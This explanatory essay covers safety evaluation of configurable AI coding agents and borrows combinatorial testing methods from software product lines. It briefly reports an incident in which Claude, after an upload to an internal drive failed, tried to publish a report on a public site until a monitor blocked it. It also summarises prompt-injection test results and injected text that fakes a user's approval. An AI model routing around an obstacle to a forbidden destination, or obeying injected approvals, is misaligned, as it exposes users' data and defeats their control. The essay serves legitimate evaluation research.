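# Evaluating AI agents whose safety depends on optional runtime configuration

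## What can be switched in an agent, and what it means for a test result to transfer

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. A coding agent, for instance, reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next step. Much of such an agent's safety depends on settings outside the model, such as whether a person must approve a command, whether commands can reach the internet, and which folders the agent can write to. Users can change many of these settings when they start the agent, and some while it is working. A safety evaluation runs the agent with one combination of settings, but users run it with others.

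Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run under very different restrictions depending on its settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default keeps network access off, writes only inside the current workspace, and stops for the user's approval before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. One command-line flag removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, the operating system's limits on what commands can access. The flag also switches web search from a cache that OpenAI maintains to live pages.

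A safety score for Codex depends on the mode in which it was tested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives results from Trajectory Labs, a testing firm Anthropic commissioned. The firm tested prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that is meant to make it follow instructions its user did not give. It ran 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in Codex. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that end in the defined harm) was 19.03% in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, which works out to 137 and 42 of 720 attempts. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser integration, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own integrations. These are reasons for caution about the absolute rates, but less so about the gap between two modes of the same product.

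The 19.03% figure is for the agent without restrictions, and the 5.83% figure is for Codex under Auto-review, where a second AI agent decides on approval requests. By default, Codex sends those requests to the user, so the 5.83% figure does not quite apply to Codex as it ships, and neither figure covers users who answer the requests themselves.

### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network that chooses each action. The harness is the software around it, which calls the model in a loop, manages its context (the text it receives on each call), provides tools and enforces permissions. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, divide the harness into an inner harness, which is the code, including the built-in system prompt, and an outer harness, which is the configuration users add. A scaffold is the part of a harness that determines how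 a task is split up and presented to the model.

An option is a setting that someone can change without retraining the model. A configuration is a complete choice of model, harness version and options. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines "configuration" in nearly the same way, as the exact tested system and conditions "beyond the model name".

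A guardrail is any optional layer that restricts what an agent may do, such as a fixed rule or an approval step. A monitor is a guardrail that reviews the agent's actions or inputs and can flag or block them. The Auto-review agent is an example. The tool set is the list of tools the agent can call, and scope is the data, accounts and systems those tools can reach. Two agents with the same tool set can differ greatly in scope. For example, the same email tool could be connected to an empty test account in one agent and to ten years of correspondence in another.

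Some options restrict an agent and others extend it. In the *settings reference* for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a deny rule blocks named tools, files or commands, while an allow rule lets a command run without a prompt and another setting gives access to additional directories. A test will usually overstate the risk if users add a restriction that the test lacked, but it may greatly understate the risk if they add a tool. Restrictions can sometimes increase risk, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but a monitor blocked it.

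Options also differ in who can change them and when. The built-in system prompt comes with each release of the harness. An organisation's administrators can impose managed settings, some of which users cannot override. Below these, a user's settings file supplies starting values, and command-line flags can replace many of them for one session. Users can also change some options during a session. A Codex user can switch to read-only mode with a typed command, and a Claude Code user can add a directory or change the model. One session may therefore use several configurations, and a record of its starting settings covers only the first.

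### Eight mechanisms and 185 keys

In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of five coding agents and found eight mechanisms that let developers configure an agent through files stored with a project's code.

| Mechanism | What it does | Agents offering it through project files |
|---|---|---|
| Context files | Load project information into the context each session | All five |
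| Settings | Control the tool's behaviour for the project | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini |
| Skills | Supply reusable knowledge and workflows | All five |
| Subagents | Run specialised agents in parallel, each with its own context | Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor |
| Commands | Give users shortcuts for prepared prompts | Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini |
| Hooks | Run scripts at set points in the agent's work | Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Gemini |
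| Rules | Add system-level instructions | Codex, Cursor |
| MCP servers | Connect outside tools or data through the Model Context Protocol | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini |

Copilot lacks four of the eight in this form. Its users configure settings and MCP servers on GitHub's website, and commands and rules were not available for it when the researchers checked. In the 2,853 repositories that Galster and colleagues examined, context files were the most common mechanism and often the only one. Among agents with enough data to judge, the only other mechanisms to pass 20% adoption were rules in Cursor projects and settings in Gemini projects. Deployed configurations may vary more than these results suggest, because the survey covers only files that a project shares and misses users' private settings, flags and mid-session changes.

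Those private settings are numerous. Baltes and Treude counted 185 settings keys in the October 2026 documentation for Claude Code alone. If each were an independent yes-or-no choice, there would be 2<sup>185</sup> combinations, or about 5 × 10<sup>55</sup>. The true number is different because many keys take more than two values, and a list of permission rules can grow without limit. But some keys, such as the one for the language of replies, probably have little bearing on safety, and some do nothing unless another key is present.

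### Counting valid configurations

Software engineers describe such spaces with a feature model, a formal list of a system's options and the rules for combining them. The idea comes from software product lines, which are families of related programs that share parts. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) defines *F* as the set of features, a configuration as the subset of *F* that is present, and the feature model as a logical formula that every valid subset satisfies. A product line with *n* features has up to 2<sup>n</sup> products.

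Take an invented agent with five options:

- *N*: commands can reach the network.
- *P*: a proxy limits network traffic to listed sites.
- *A*: the agent stops for approval before risky actions.
- *V*: an automatic reviewer answers approval requests in place of the user.
- *D*: the agent can write outside the project's directory.

Two constraints apply, both borrowed from Codex: *P* requires *N*, since a proxy does nothing when the network is off, and *V* requires *A*, since a reviewer needs requests to review. Without constraints there would be 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 configurations. The first constraint leaves three of the four combinations of *N* and *P*, the second leaves three of the four combinations of *A* and *V*, and *D* is free. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 valid configurations. (Codex does let a user switch on the proxy while the network is off. The combination is pointless, not forbidden,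 and a tester drops it because it behaves like one already on the list.)

Testing all 18 configurations at 720 attempts each would take 12,960 attempts. That is feasible, but each additional option that can be switched on or off independently doubles that number. Software testers therefore often use a covering array, a smaller set of configurations in which every valid combination of settings for any two options, or any three, appears at least once.

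The toy model also clarifies the Codex comparison. Codex as it ships corresponds roughly to {*A*}, Auto-review to {*A*, *V*}, and Full Access to {*N*, *D*}. Auto-review and Full Access differ in four of the five options, so the 13.2-point difference between their attack success rates reflects all four changes together. We can't infer from it what would happen to a user who kept the approvals and only turned on the network.

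### Risk, deployed risk and interaction

The risk of a configuration *c* is the probability that a task given to the agent in that configuration ends in a defined harm:

$$R(c) = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x,c)$$

Here *P*(*x*) is how often task *x* occurs, and *h*(*x*,*c*) is the probability that the agent, in configuration *c*, causes the harm on that task. The form comes from software reliability, where engineers call *P* the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses it to argue that two people running the same program can face different probabilities of failure, because one of them more often encounters inputs that trigger faults. Zhao separates reliability from safety and security, which need their own analysis of hazards and threats. That warning applies here because attackers choose tasks on purpose, so no stable *P* exists for attacks.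 The 5.83% for Codex is a risk per attack attempt over 72 chosen scenarios, and does not measure how many ordinary sessions contain an attack.

Deployed risk is the average of *R*(*c*) over configurations, weighted by the share *w*(*c*) of use that each one gets:

$$R_{\text{deployed}} = \sum_c w(c)\,R(c), \qquad \sum_c w(c) = 1$$

The weights can change while every *R*(*c*) stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among users with 750 sessions. As a hypothetical example, if Codex users similarly chose Full Access in 20% of sessions and Auto-review in the rest, the average attack success rate would be 0.8 × 5.83% + 0.2 × 19.03%, or about 8.5%. If the Full Access share rose to 40%, the average would rise to 11.1%, even though the rate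 in each mode was unchanged.

This arithmetic assumes that people use every configuration for the same tasks, which is probably false. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks on its public API, but in 67% on highly complex ones. A careful evaluator would compute each *R*(*c*) from the tasks that people use *c* for.

The remaining formula concerns two options at once. An interaction exists when the effect of one option depends on whether another is on. Write *R*(11) for the risk with both on, *R*(10) and *R*(01) for the risk with only one of them on, and *R*(00) for the risk with neither. The interaction is

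$$I = R(11) - R(10) - R(01) + R(00)$$

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the same expression for trials that test two treatments together. In the following invented numbers, the first digit stands for removing approval prompts and the second for switching on the network:

| | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | *R*(00) = 1% | *R*(01) = 3% |
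| Prompts removed | *R*(10) = 2% | *R*(11) = 14% |

Removing the prompts alone adds one point, and switching on the network alone adds two. A tester who measured only those changes and added them up would predict 4% for the agent with both, but the table shows 14%. The interaction is *I* = 14 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 10 points. Averaging hides it, because removing the prompts adds one point with the network off and eleven with it on, and the average of six is wrong for every user. Walter and Belo also warn that in clinical trials even a small interaction can substantially bias the averaged effect of a treatment.

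They add that if two factors don't interact on one scale, they do interact on another. In the example, the prompts alone double the risk and the network alone triples it, so someone thinking in ratios would expect 6% for the combination, not 4%. Percentage points are usually the better unit for a safety decision, because a change in points translates directly into a change in the expected number of harmful sessions.

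In real agents, the protection one option gives can depend on another. According to Claude Code's settings reference, a rule against reading a secrets file stops the built-in file tools and shell commands that name the file, but not a recursive search that reads everything in a folder without naming the file. Blocking such a search requires the sandbox, which is switched on separately.

### Three ways a result fails to transfer

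A result transfers when it holds, within a stated margin, for the deployed configuration. With *t* for the tested configuration, *d* for the deployed one and *m* for the margin, a safety claim usually needs only an upper bound, *R*(*d*) ≤ *R*(*t*) + *m*. The margin cannot be much smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. If the 720 Auto-review attempts were independent, the 95% interval around 5.83% would extend about 1.7 percentage points either way. Ten repeats of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, and Zhao notes that dependence can leave 2,000 observations with far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Showing that two configurations agree to within one percentage point would require a larger test.

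A test result can fail to transfer because nobody tested the deployed configuration, as with the Codex user who answers approval prompts in person. An untested configuration is not necessarily riskier, but calling it safe requires arguing that its difference from the tested configuration is harmless, and an unmeasured interaction can make that argument wrong.

A different failure occurs when the tested configuration was not the one the report described, which can happen if the running system does not match the settings on file. OpenAI warns that the Codex sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, a common way of isolating software for tests, if the container blocks operations that the sandbox needs. In that case, the company advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. An evaluation report that said only "Codex, default settings"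 would then be wrong about the main guardrail. Readers often cannot check this. Baltes and Treude annotated 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers and found that the papers gave the exact version of every harness used for only 15 of the experiments. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the model, its reasoning setting, the tools available to it, the harness and the safeguards.

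A configuration can also change after the test. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Codex and Claude Code that were public on July 17, 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote could change the figures. In the same announcement, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permission mode on several plans, so people who had never changed a setting would soon be running a different configuration. Rerunning every test after every change is seldom practical. Murphy and colleagues offer a less laborious method for product lines that already have an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each safety claim to its evidence. Their analysis identifies which parts of the argument a change puts in doubt, and for which products. It requires a feature model and a written argument, so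 it can't be applied to an attack success rate published alone.

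## Configurable software: bugs that need several options, and the test of every JHipster configuration

Telephone engineers dealt with interactions between options decades before anyone built an AI agent. For example, call waiting sounds a tone when a second caller rings during a conversation, so that the customer can switch between the calls. Call forwarding on busy sends a caller to another number when the line is in use. Each service works on its own. But if a customer has both and a second call arrives during a conversation, the exchange has to either sound the tone or forward the call, and neither service's design determines which. A test with a single call would not reveal the problem, because neither service acts until the line is busy. Engineers call this a feature interaction and have held workshops on the subject since 1992.

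The telephone customer merely gets a surprise. In other software, a combination of options can crash the program. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than ten thousand options that people set before compiling it, and switching an option off usually removes the lines of code that belong to it. Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski (2014), in *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, searched the kernel's history for repairs of bugs that appear in some configurations but not in others, and analysed 42 of them by hand. One was in the driver for the TWL4030, a power-management chip. In their simplified version of the code, the crash happens like this:

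1. Someone builds a kernel with the option TWL4030_CORE on, which includes the driver. This option requires another, IRQ_DOMAIN, which supplies a function for registering interrupts (the signals by which hardware asks for the processor's attention).
2. When the driver starts, it creates a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, and sets it to null, meaning that it points at nothing.
3. If the option OF_IRQ is on, the next line points it at valid data. If OF_IRQ is off, that line is missing from the compiled kernel.
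4. The driver passes the pointer to the registration function.
5. The function tries to read the data at that address. If the pointer is still null, the kernel crashes.

The crash therefore needs TWL4030_CORE on and OF_IRQ off. A kernel without the driver runs normally whether OF_IRQ is on or off, and so does a kernel with both. OF_IRQ acts like a guardrail that is needed only when the driver is present. In the notation for two options introduced earlier, with the driver as the first digit and OF_IRQ as the second, *R*(10) is 1 and the other three risks are 0, so *I* = 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

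An earlier repair had helped to cause the bug. A developer had made the driver depend on IRQ_DOMAIN to fix a build error, which had side effects. The final repair removed that dependency and made the missing line conditional on IRQ_DOMAIN instead of OF_IRQ. The driver and IRQ_DOMAIN belong to different parts of the kernel, and most Linux developers work on only one part. Abal and colleagues found 30 bugs that involved an option defined in a different part of the kernel from the bug.

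In the right configuration, a compiler reports 17 of these 42 bugs as errors or warnings when it builds the kernel. Abal and colleagues take the fact that developers accepted the faulty code as evidence that the developers had compiled only configurations in which the problem did not appear.

### How many options a fault needs

If every fault needed only one or two particular settings, a tester could find them all with few configurations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares several collections of failure reports by the number of conditions needed to trigger each failure. The conditions include input values as well as options. For example, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a two-condition failure in which a medical device failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow volume was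 below 2.2 litres per minute.

In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In reports on an early Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues found a similar pattern after adding 329 error reports from a NASA data system. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. NIST calls this the interaction rule.

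Two collections of faults that depend on compile-time options give comparable counts. One is the Linux collection. The other is from *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016), in which Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues gathered 135 known faults from 24 open-source C programs.

| Options that must have a particular setting | Linux, Abal and colleagues | 24 C programs, Medeiros and colleagues |
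|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 75 |
| 2 | 21 | 38 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 135 |

The columns overlap because Medeiros and colleagues included 30 of the Linux bugs in their own collection. Abal and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions from their sample, which they chose for variety. Still, most faults in both collections need one or two settings, and only a few need five or more. One fault in the C programs appears only when seven particular options are all off, so six is not a strict limit.

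These counts can be too high or too low. In some of the browser and server reports, it was unclear whether a condition was necessary, and the analysts counted it when in doubt, which inflates the number. But a bug database contains only faults that somebody has triggered, and people are less likely to trigger one that needs six unusual settings. Finding out how many such faults remain hidden would require testing every configuration of a real program.

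### Choosing which configurations to run

Testers who cannot run every configuration have several standard ways of choosing a sample. With three yes-or-no options, and 1 for on and 0 for off, they work like this:

| Method | How it chooses | Sample for three options |
|---|---|---|
| Most-enabled-disabled | As many options on as possible, then as many off as possible | 111, 000 |
| One-enabled | Each option on while the others are off | 100, 010, 001 |
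| One-disabled | Each option off while the others are on | 011, 101, 110 |
| Random | Any valid configurations, drawn by chance | For example 010, 110 |
| Pairwise, or 2-wise | Every combination of settings for any two options appears at least once | 000, 011, 101, 110 |

Suppose the first digit stands for the TWL4030 driver, the second for OF_IRQ and the third for an unrelated option. The crash occurs in 100 and 101. Most-enabled-disabled misses it because the bug needs the first option on and the second off. One-enabled finds it with 100, while one-disabled and pairwise find it with 101. Random sampling may or may not find it.

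Abal and colleagues recommended one-disabled for Linux, because 20 of the 42 bugs they studied needed exactly one option off and another 20 needed only that some options be on. If the options were independent, one-disabled would find 40 of the 42 bugs, and a single configuration with everything on would find 20. One-disabled requires one configuration for every option, which for Linux means thousands.

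Pairwise sampling is the smallest case of t-wise coverage that deals with interactions. Here are its four runs for three options *A*, *B* and *C*:

| Run | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once each, but no run has all three options on. An agent with three tools that cause harm only when all three are connected would pass all four tests, and the tester could correctly report 100% pairwise coverage.

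The tester can choose which three-option combinations to leave out. Swapping every 0 and 1 in the sample gives 111, 100, 010 and 001, which also cover every pair and include the configuration with every option on. If one combination looks more dangerous than the rest, it makes sense to choose a sample that includes it. Covering all combinations of three options would take all eight configurations.

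### Eleven runs for 185 options

Pairwise samples grow very slowly. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that *N* runs can cover every pair among *k* independent yes-or-no options exactly when

$$k \le \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

The right-hand side is the number of ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ things from *N* − 1, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. It is 126 for *N* = 10 and 210 for *N* = 11. Baltes and Treude counted 185 settings keys for Claude Code. If every key were an independent yes-or-no choice, ten runs would be too few, but eleven would be enough.

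The eleven runs are easy to construct. Run 1 has every option off, which covers "both off" for every pair. Each option is on in exactly six of the other ten runs, with a different set of six for each option. There are 210 such sets, enough for 185 options. Any two options have different sets of the same size, so at least one run has only the first option on and at least one has only the second on. Two sets of six chosen from ten runs must overlap, so at least one run has both on. With *N* = 4, the same method produces the four runs above.

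At 720 attack attempts per run, as in the Codex test, these eleven configurations would take 7,920 attempts, compared with 12,960 for all 18 configurations of the invented five-option agent. But some real settings have more than two values. Two settings with ten values each have 100 combinations, and each run can test only one of them, so pairwise coverage takes at least 100 runs. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that achieves pairwise coverage of 20 such inputs in 180 runs. They estimate that covering combinations of four inputs would take about 20,000 runs.

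Constraints also change the answer. In the five-option agent, *P* (a network proxy) requires *N* (network access), and *V* (an automatic reviewer) requires *A* (approval requests). *D*, writing outside the project directory, is free. Five runs cover every valid pair:

| Run | *N* | *P* | *A* | *V* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
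| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sample needs at least five runs because, under the constraints, no two of these five pairs of settings can occur in the same run: *N* off with *A* off, *N* off with *V* on, *P* on with *A* off, *P* on with *V* on, and *N* on with *P* off. Without constraints, the formula gives six runs for five options, so here the constraints reduce the number by one. More often they make samples larger, because options that exclude each other have to go into separate runs.

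*How Low Can We Go?* (Krupke, Perk and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to real programs. Its algorithm, SampLNS, starts from a complete sample, then repeatedly deletes some of the configurations and computes the fewest that can replace them. It also searches for a large set of combinations that exclude each other, since any sample needs at least as many configurations as there are combinations in that set. A sample that matches this minimum is provably the smallest possible. On 47 small and medium-sized systems, including one with 1,179 options, SampLNS found smaller pairwise samples than earlier methods in 85% of cases and proved 63% of its samples optimal.

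The smallest sample can leave out the configurations that most people use. In the five-option agent, Codex as it ships corresponds to {*A*}, with *N* and *V* off. No five-run sample can contain it, because four of the runs must have either *A* off or *V* on, and the remaining run must have *N* on. Full Access, {*N*, *D*}, can't appear in a five-run sample either, for similar reasons. A tester who wants direct results for these modes has to add them to the sample.

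### The test of every JHipster configuration

JHipster is an open-source program that generates the starting code for web applications. A developer answers questions about things such as the database, login method and build tool, and JHipster assembles the application from templates, including or leaving out pieces according to the answers. Version 3.6.1, from August 2016, had 48 options and 15 constraints, which allowed 162,508 valid configurations.

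In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) narrowed this space by leaving out the proprietary Oracle database and client-only and server-only applications, and by including all three of JHipster's optional testing frameworks in every configuration. They also added deployment with Docker as a yes-or-no option. This gave 26,256 configurations, and they built and tested all of them.

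Preparation took two people about four months. Different configurations needed different commands, databases and test data, so the test system had to be configurable too. The runs used 80 machines for four nights, 4,376 hours of processor time and 5.2 terabytes of disk space. Validating the test system was the hardest part, because a failed build could mean a fault in JHipster or in the equipment. In the last full run, 2,325 configurations failed with the same network error, and the researchers reran them.

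In the end 9,376 configurations failed, or 35.7%. They did not compile, or they compiled but failed during the later build, which included automated tests. Six combinations of options caused nearly all of these failures:

| Combination | Failed configurations |
|---|---|
| MariaDB database and Gradle build tool | 3,519 |
| UAA authentication and Docker | 1,703 |
| UAA authentication and Ehcache (a data cache) | 1,667 |
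| MariaDB, single-server application, no search engine, and Docker | 1,468 |
| OAuth2 authentication and an SQL database | 649 |
| MongoDB database and login through social networks | 128 |

The counts add up to 9,134, about 97% of the failures. Halin and colleagues give 99.1%, which does not match their own figures. They attribute the remaining 242 failures to their test equipment. Every fault depended on at least two options. For example, the Gradle template lacked a component that MariaDB needs. MariaDB worked with Maven, the alternative build tool, and Gradle worked with other databases, so someone testing each option separately could have approved both.

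JHipster's own developers tested 12 configurations after every change to the code, and all 12 passed. They had used technical knowledge and usage data to choose these configurations, concentrating on popular options. If they had drawn 12 configurations at random, the chance of all 12 passing would have been about 0.5%. Developers had probably already given popular options more attention and fixed more of their bugs. Less than 20% of installations used Gradle, which was involved in the most common fault.

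The 35.7% gives every configuration equal weight, so it is not the share of users who met a failure. In the earlier formula for deployed risk, the weights *w*(*c*) were probably small for many of the broken configurations. JHipster's developers made a similar point when they told Halin and colleagues that a random sample might miss a fault in a very popular option and force an emergency release. But their 12 passes were little evidence about configurations outside the popular group. Halin and colleagues did not report the faults because they wanted to see how long the community would take to find them. Users reported the MariaDB and Gradle fault in late September, about six weeks after the release, and the four-option fault in late November.

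Since the complete results were known, Halin and colleagues could check how many of the six faults each sampling method would have found. The figures with decimals are averages over repeated samples:

| Method | Configurations | Faults found, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-enabled-disabled | 2 | 0.67 |
| JHipster team's choice | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.70 |
| Dissimilarity | 12 | 2.82 |
| One-disabled | 34 | 2.40 |
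| One-enabled | 34 | 3.15 |
| Pairwise | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.49 |
| 3-wise | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.28 |
| 4-wise | 374 | 6 |
| Random | 374 | 5.58 |
| All configurations | 26,256 | 6 |

Dissimilarity sampling picks configurations that differ from one another as much as possible, and it works with any sample size. Halin and colleagues recommended it to the JHipster team, who lacked the resources to run 41 builds after every change.

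The pairwise sample had 41 configurations, although the formula gives only nine runs for 48 independent yes-or-no options. Much of the difference comes from questions with several mutually exclusive answers, such as the choice of database. The sampling tool also used a quick method that does not guarantee the smallest sample.

Random sampling did nearly as well as pairwise sampling, because most of the faults affected many configurations. Pairwise sampling presumably missed the fault that needs four options, because it only guarantees covering every combination of two. That fault broke 5.6% of all configurations, so a random sample of 41 would include an affected one about nine times in ten. The fault with MongoDB and social login needs only two options but affects 0.5% of configurations, so a random sample of the same size would catch it less than one time in five. Pairwise sampling is guaranteed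 to catch it, because *t*-wise sampling finds every fault that needs at most *t* options, however rare.

The 3-wise sample also found the four-option fault, but only by luck, because it was not guaranteed to include that combination. It found every fault with 126 configurations, less than 0.5% of the total.

Halin and colleagues tested every configuration, but they could not test everything that each application might do. On average, the tests ran 44.5% of the Java code and 32.2% of the JavaScript, so they could have missed faults elsewhere in the code, including ones that depend on more options. For faults that a failed build can reveal, though, the result is reassuring about bug databases, because the JHipster community also learned of all six faults without testing every configuration.

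### Ten sampling algorithms and 135 known faults

JHipster is one program with six faults, so the ranking of methods could differ for other programs. Medeiros and colleagues compared ten sampling algorithms on their 135 faults in C programs. Without running the programs, they worked out which configurations contain each known fault, then checked whether an algorithm's sample included at least one of those configurations. This assumes that a tester who runs a faulty configuration will notice the fault.

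Under simple conditions, with each source file sampled separately and no constraints, every algorithm caught at least 66% of the faults. Most-enabled-disabled, one-enabled and one-disabled each caught between 78% and 80%. Pairwise sampling and random sampling caught about 92%, and 5-wise and 6-wise sampling caught all of them. Some combinations of methods caught nearly as many faults with smaller samples. One-enabled, one-disabled and pairwise together caught 134 faults with 5.3 configurations per file, while 6-wise alone used about 10.

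Medeiros and colleagues ranked most-enabled-disabled as the most efficient method because it needed the fewest configurations per fault found. It was also efficient in JHipster, where it found an average of 0.67 faults with two configurations. But a tester who tested only those two would miss most of the faults. The method's success also depended on which configurations the tool picked, and the first ones it returned for JHipster revealed no faults.

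One-disabled did much worse in JHipster than in the C programs, probably for two reasons. First, more than half of the C faults depend on a single option, and one-disabled or one-enabled will usually catch such faults, but JHipster had none. Second, testers can't switch on every JHipster option except one, because an application can't use both MariaDB and MongoDB as its main database, so the sample depends on which database the tool selects. An agent's settings include both independent options and mutually exclusive ones, so neither study shows which method would suit it best.

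When Medeiros and colleagues added realistic constraints, they could not compute the larger t-wise samples for Linux, which had 293,826 constraint clauses in the version they analysed. Their attempt at a 3-wise sample ran out of memory with 120 gigabytes, and a developer of another tool estimated that computing one could take months and 1.6 terabytes. Even the pairwise tool missed some valid pairs, and therefore some faults that pairwise coverage should guarantee to find.

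Treating the whole program as one system instead of going file by file made every t-wise method infeasible at this scale, but the simpler methods still worked. Of seven Linux faults that spanned several files, one-enabled and one-disabled each found all seven, most-enabled-disabled found five, and random sampling found four.

Agents have far fewer options than Linux, so the computation is less of an obstacle for them. Running each configuration is the larger burden, and testers can reduce it by concentrating on the options that matter for safety. *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (Pett, Thüm and colleagues, 2024) lets the tester set a different level of coverage for each group of options, for instance 3-wise for a critical group, pairwise for another and none for the rest. This gives smaller samples when few options are critical, but it ignores interactions between the groups. In Claude Code, a tester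 could leave out the option that sets the language of replies, but would be assuming that the language does not affect how well a monitor reads them.

### Options that are on but have no effect

A sample can contain the right combination of settings and still not test it. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (Krieter, Thüm and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an error planted in code from BusyBox, a collection of small Unix programs. A file-transfer program declares a variable only if the block-size option is on, but a debugging line uses that variable. The error seems to need two settings, debugging on and block sizes off.

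But all of this code sits inside a larger block that is compiled only if the file-transfer program is on, along with support for either downloads or uploads. The error therefore needs four settings. Krieter and colleagues show a pairwise sample of seven configurations, one of which has debugging on and block sizes off. In that configuration the file-transfer program is off, so the faulty code is absent and the build succeeds.

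Their solution covers combinations of code conditions instead of combinations of options. A presence condition is the logical formula that determines whether a line of code is included. The debugging line is included when file transfer is on, debugging is on, and downloads or uploads are on. The algorithm extracts these conditions from the source code and chooses configurations so that every valid combination of *t* conditions, each true or false, occurs at least once. A pairwise sample must therefore include a configuration in which the debugging line is present and the variable's declaration is absent, which exposes the error. Across 27 real systems, the samples were mostly smaller than ordinary t-wise samples, because different settings that produce the same code don't need separate runs.

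Source code can also help testers decide which configurations to test first. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that looks for variables and functions shared by the code of several options. If one option's code sets a variable and another option's code uses it, a configuration with only the second option is suspicious. The TWL4030 crash fits this pattern. On a public collection of known bugs, the method placed a faulty configuration among the first three in 78% of cases, compared with 26.1% for random order.

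Parts of an agent's harness allow the same kind of analysis. A tester can work out when a permission setting has no effect by reading the conditions in the code that enforces it. The source code may not reveal a similar problem with monitors. If the test tasks never lead the agent to attempt anything risky, the monitor is on in every run but never has to block an action. The settings count as covered, although the test provides no evidence that the monitor works.

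### What is different about agents

A JHipster configuration that contained one of the six faults failed every time, but an agent given the same task twice in the same configuration can cause harm only once. In the Codex test described earlier, 5.83% of attacks succeeded in Auto-review mode. At that rate, a tester who made a single attempt would see no harm 94% of the time, and would need about 50 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A covering array still helps to choose which of an agent's configurations to test, but one run of each is not enough. Measuring how much each option changes the risk takes many repetitions and often a different plan, such as a fractional factorial design, which balances the runs so that the tester can separate the effects of the options.

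Harm is also harder to recognise than a failed build. A test needs an oracle, which NIST's *Our Research Program* describes as the expected output for each test. For JHipster, the compiler and the automated tests served as the oracle. When Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site, a successful upload would have produced no error message. Recognising the harm required knowing that the user wanted the report on an internal drive. If the person or model judging the results misses some of the harm, a faulty configuration can pass even though the sample contained it. Medeiros and colleagues assume perfect detection, so their percentages don't account for such misses.

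The third difference is that agents can be configured in ordinary language. Kuhn and colleagues say that testing all combinations of a few parameters is effectively exhaustive only if each parameter has a small set of distinct values and the program's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. For a number such as altitude, testers can divide the range into groups and assume that the program treats all values in a group alike. They have no comparable basis for grouping instructions. "Ask before deleting anything" and "Check with me about deletions" may lead an agent to behave the same way, but only a test can show whether they do. Context files, which Galster and colleagues found to be the most common way of configuring coding agents in shared projects, consist entirely of such text. An agent's session is also a long sequence of events, in which an early message can affect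 a decision many steps later.

Two options of an agent can also interact without sharing any code, because the model reads the text that both supply. An instruction in a context file can conflict with a tool's description, for example, and a search for shared variables would not find the conflict. The text can also come from outside the configuration. An email that the agent reads during a task may contain a claim that the user has already approved a payment, and if the agent acts on it, the effect is much like switching off an approval step. A tester can add "hostile text present" to the feature model as another yes-or-no option, but attackers can word such text in endless ways, and an agent that ignores one version may follow the next.

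## Six models under four scaffolds: a controlled study of safety benchmark scores

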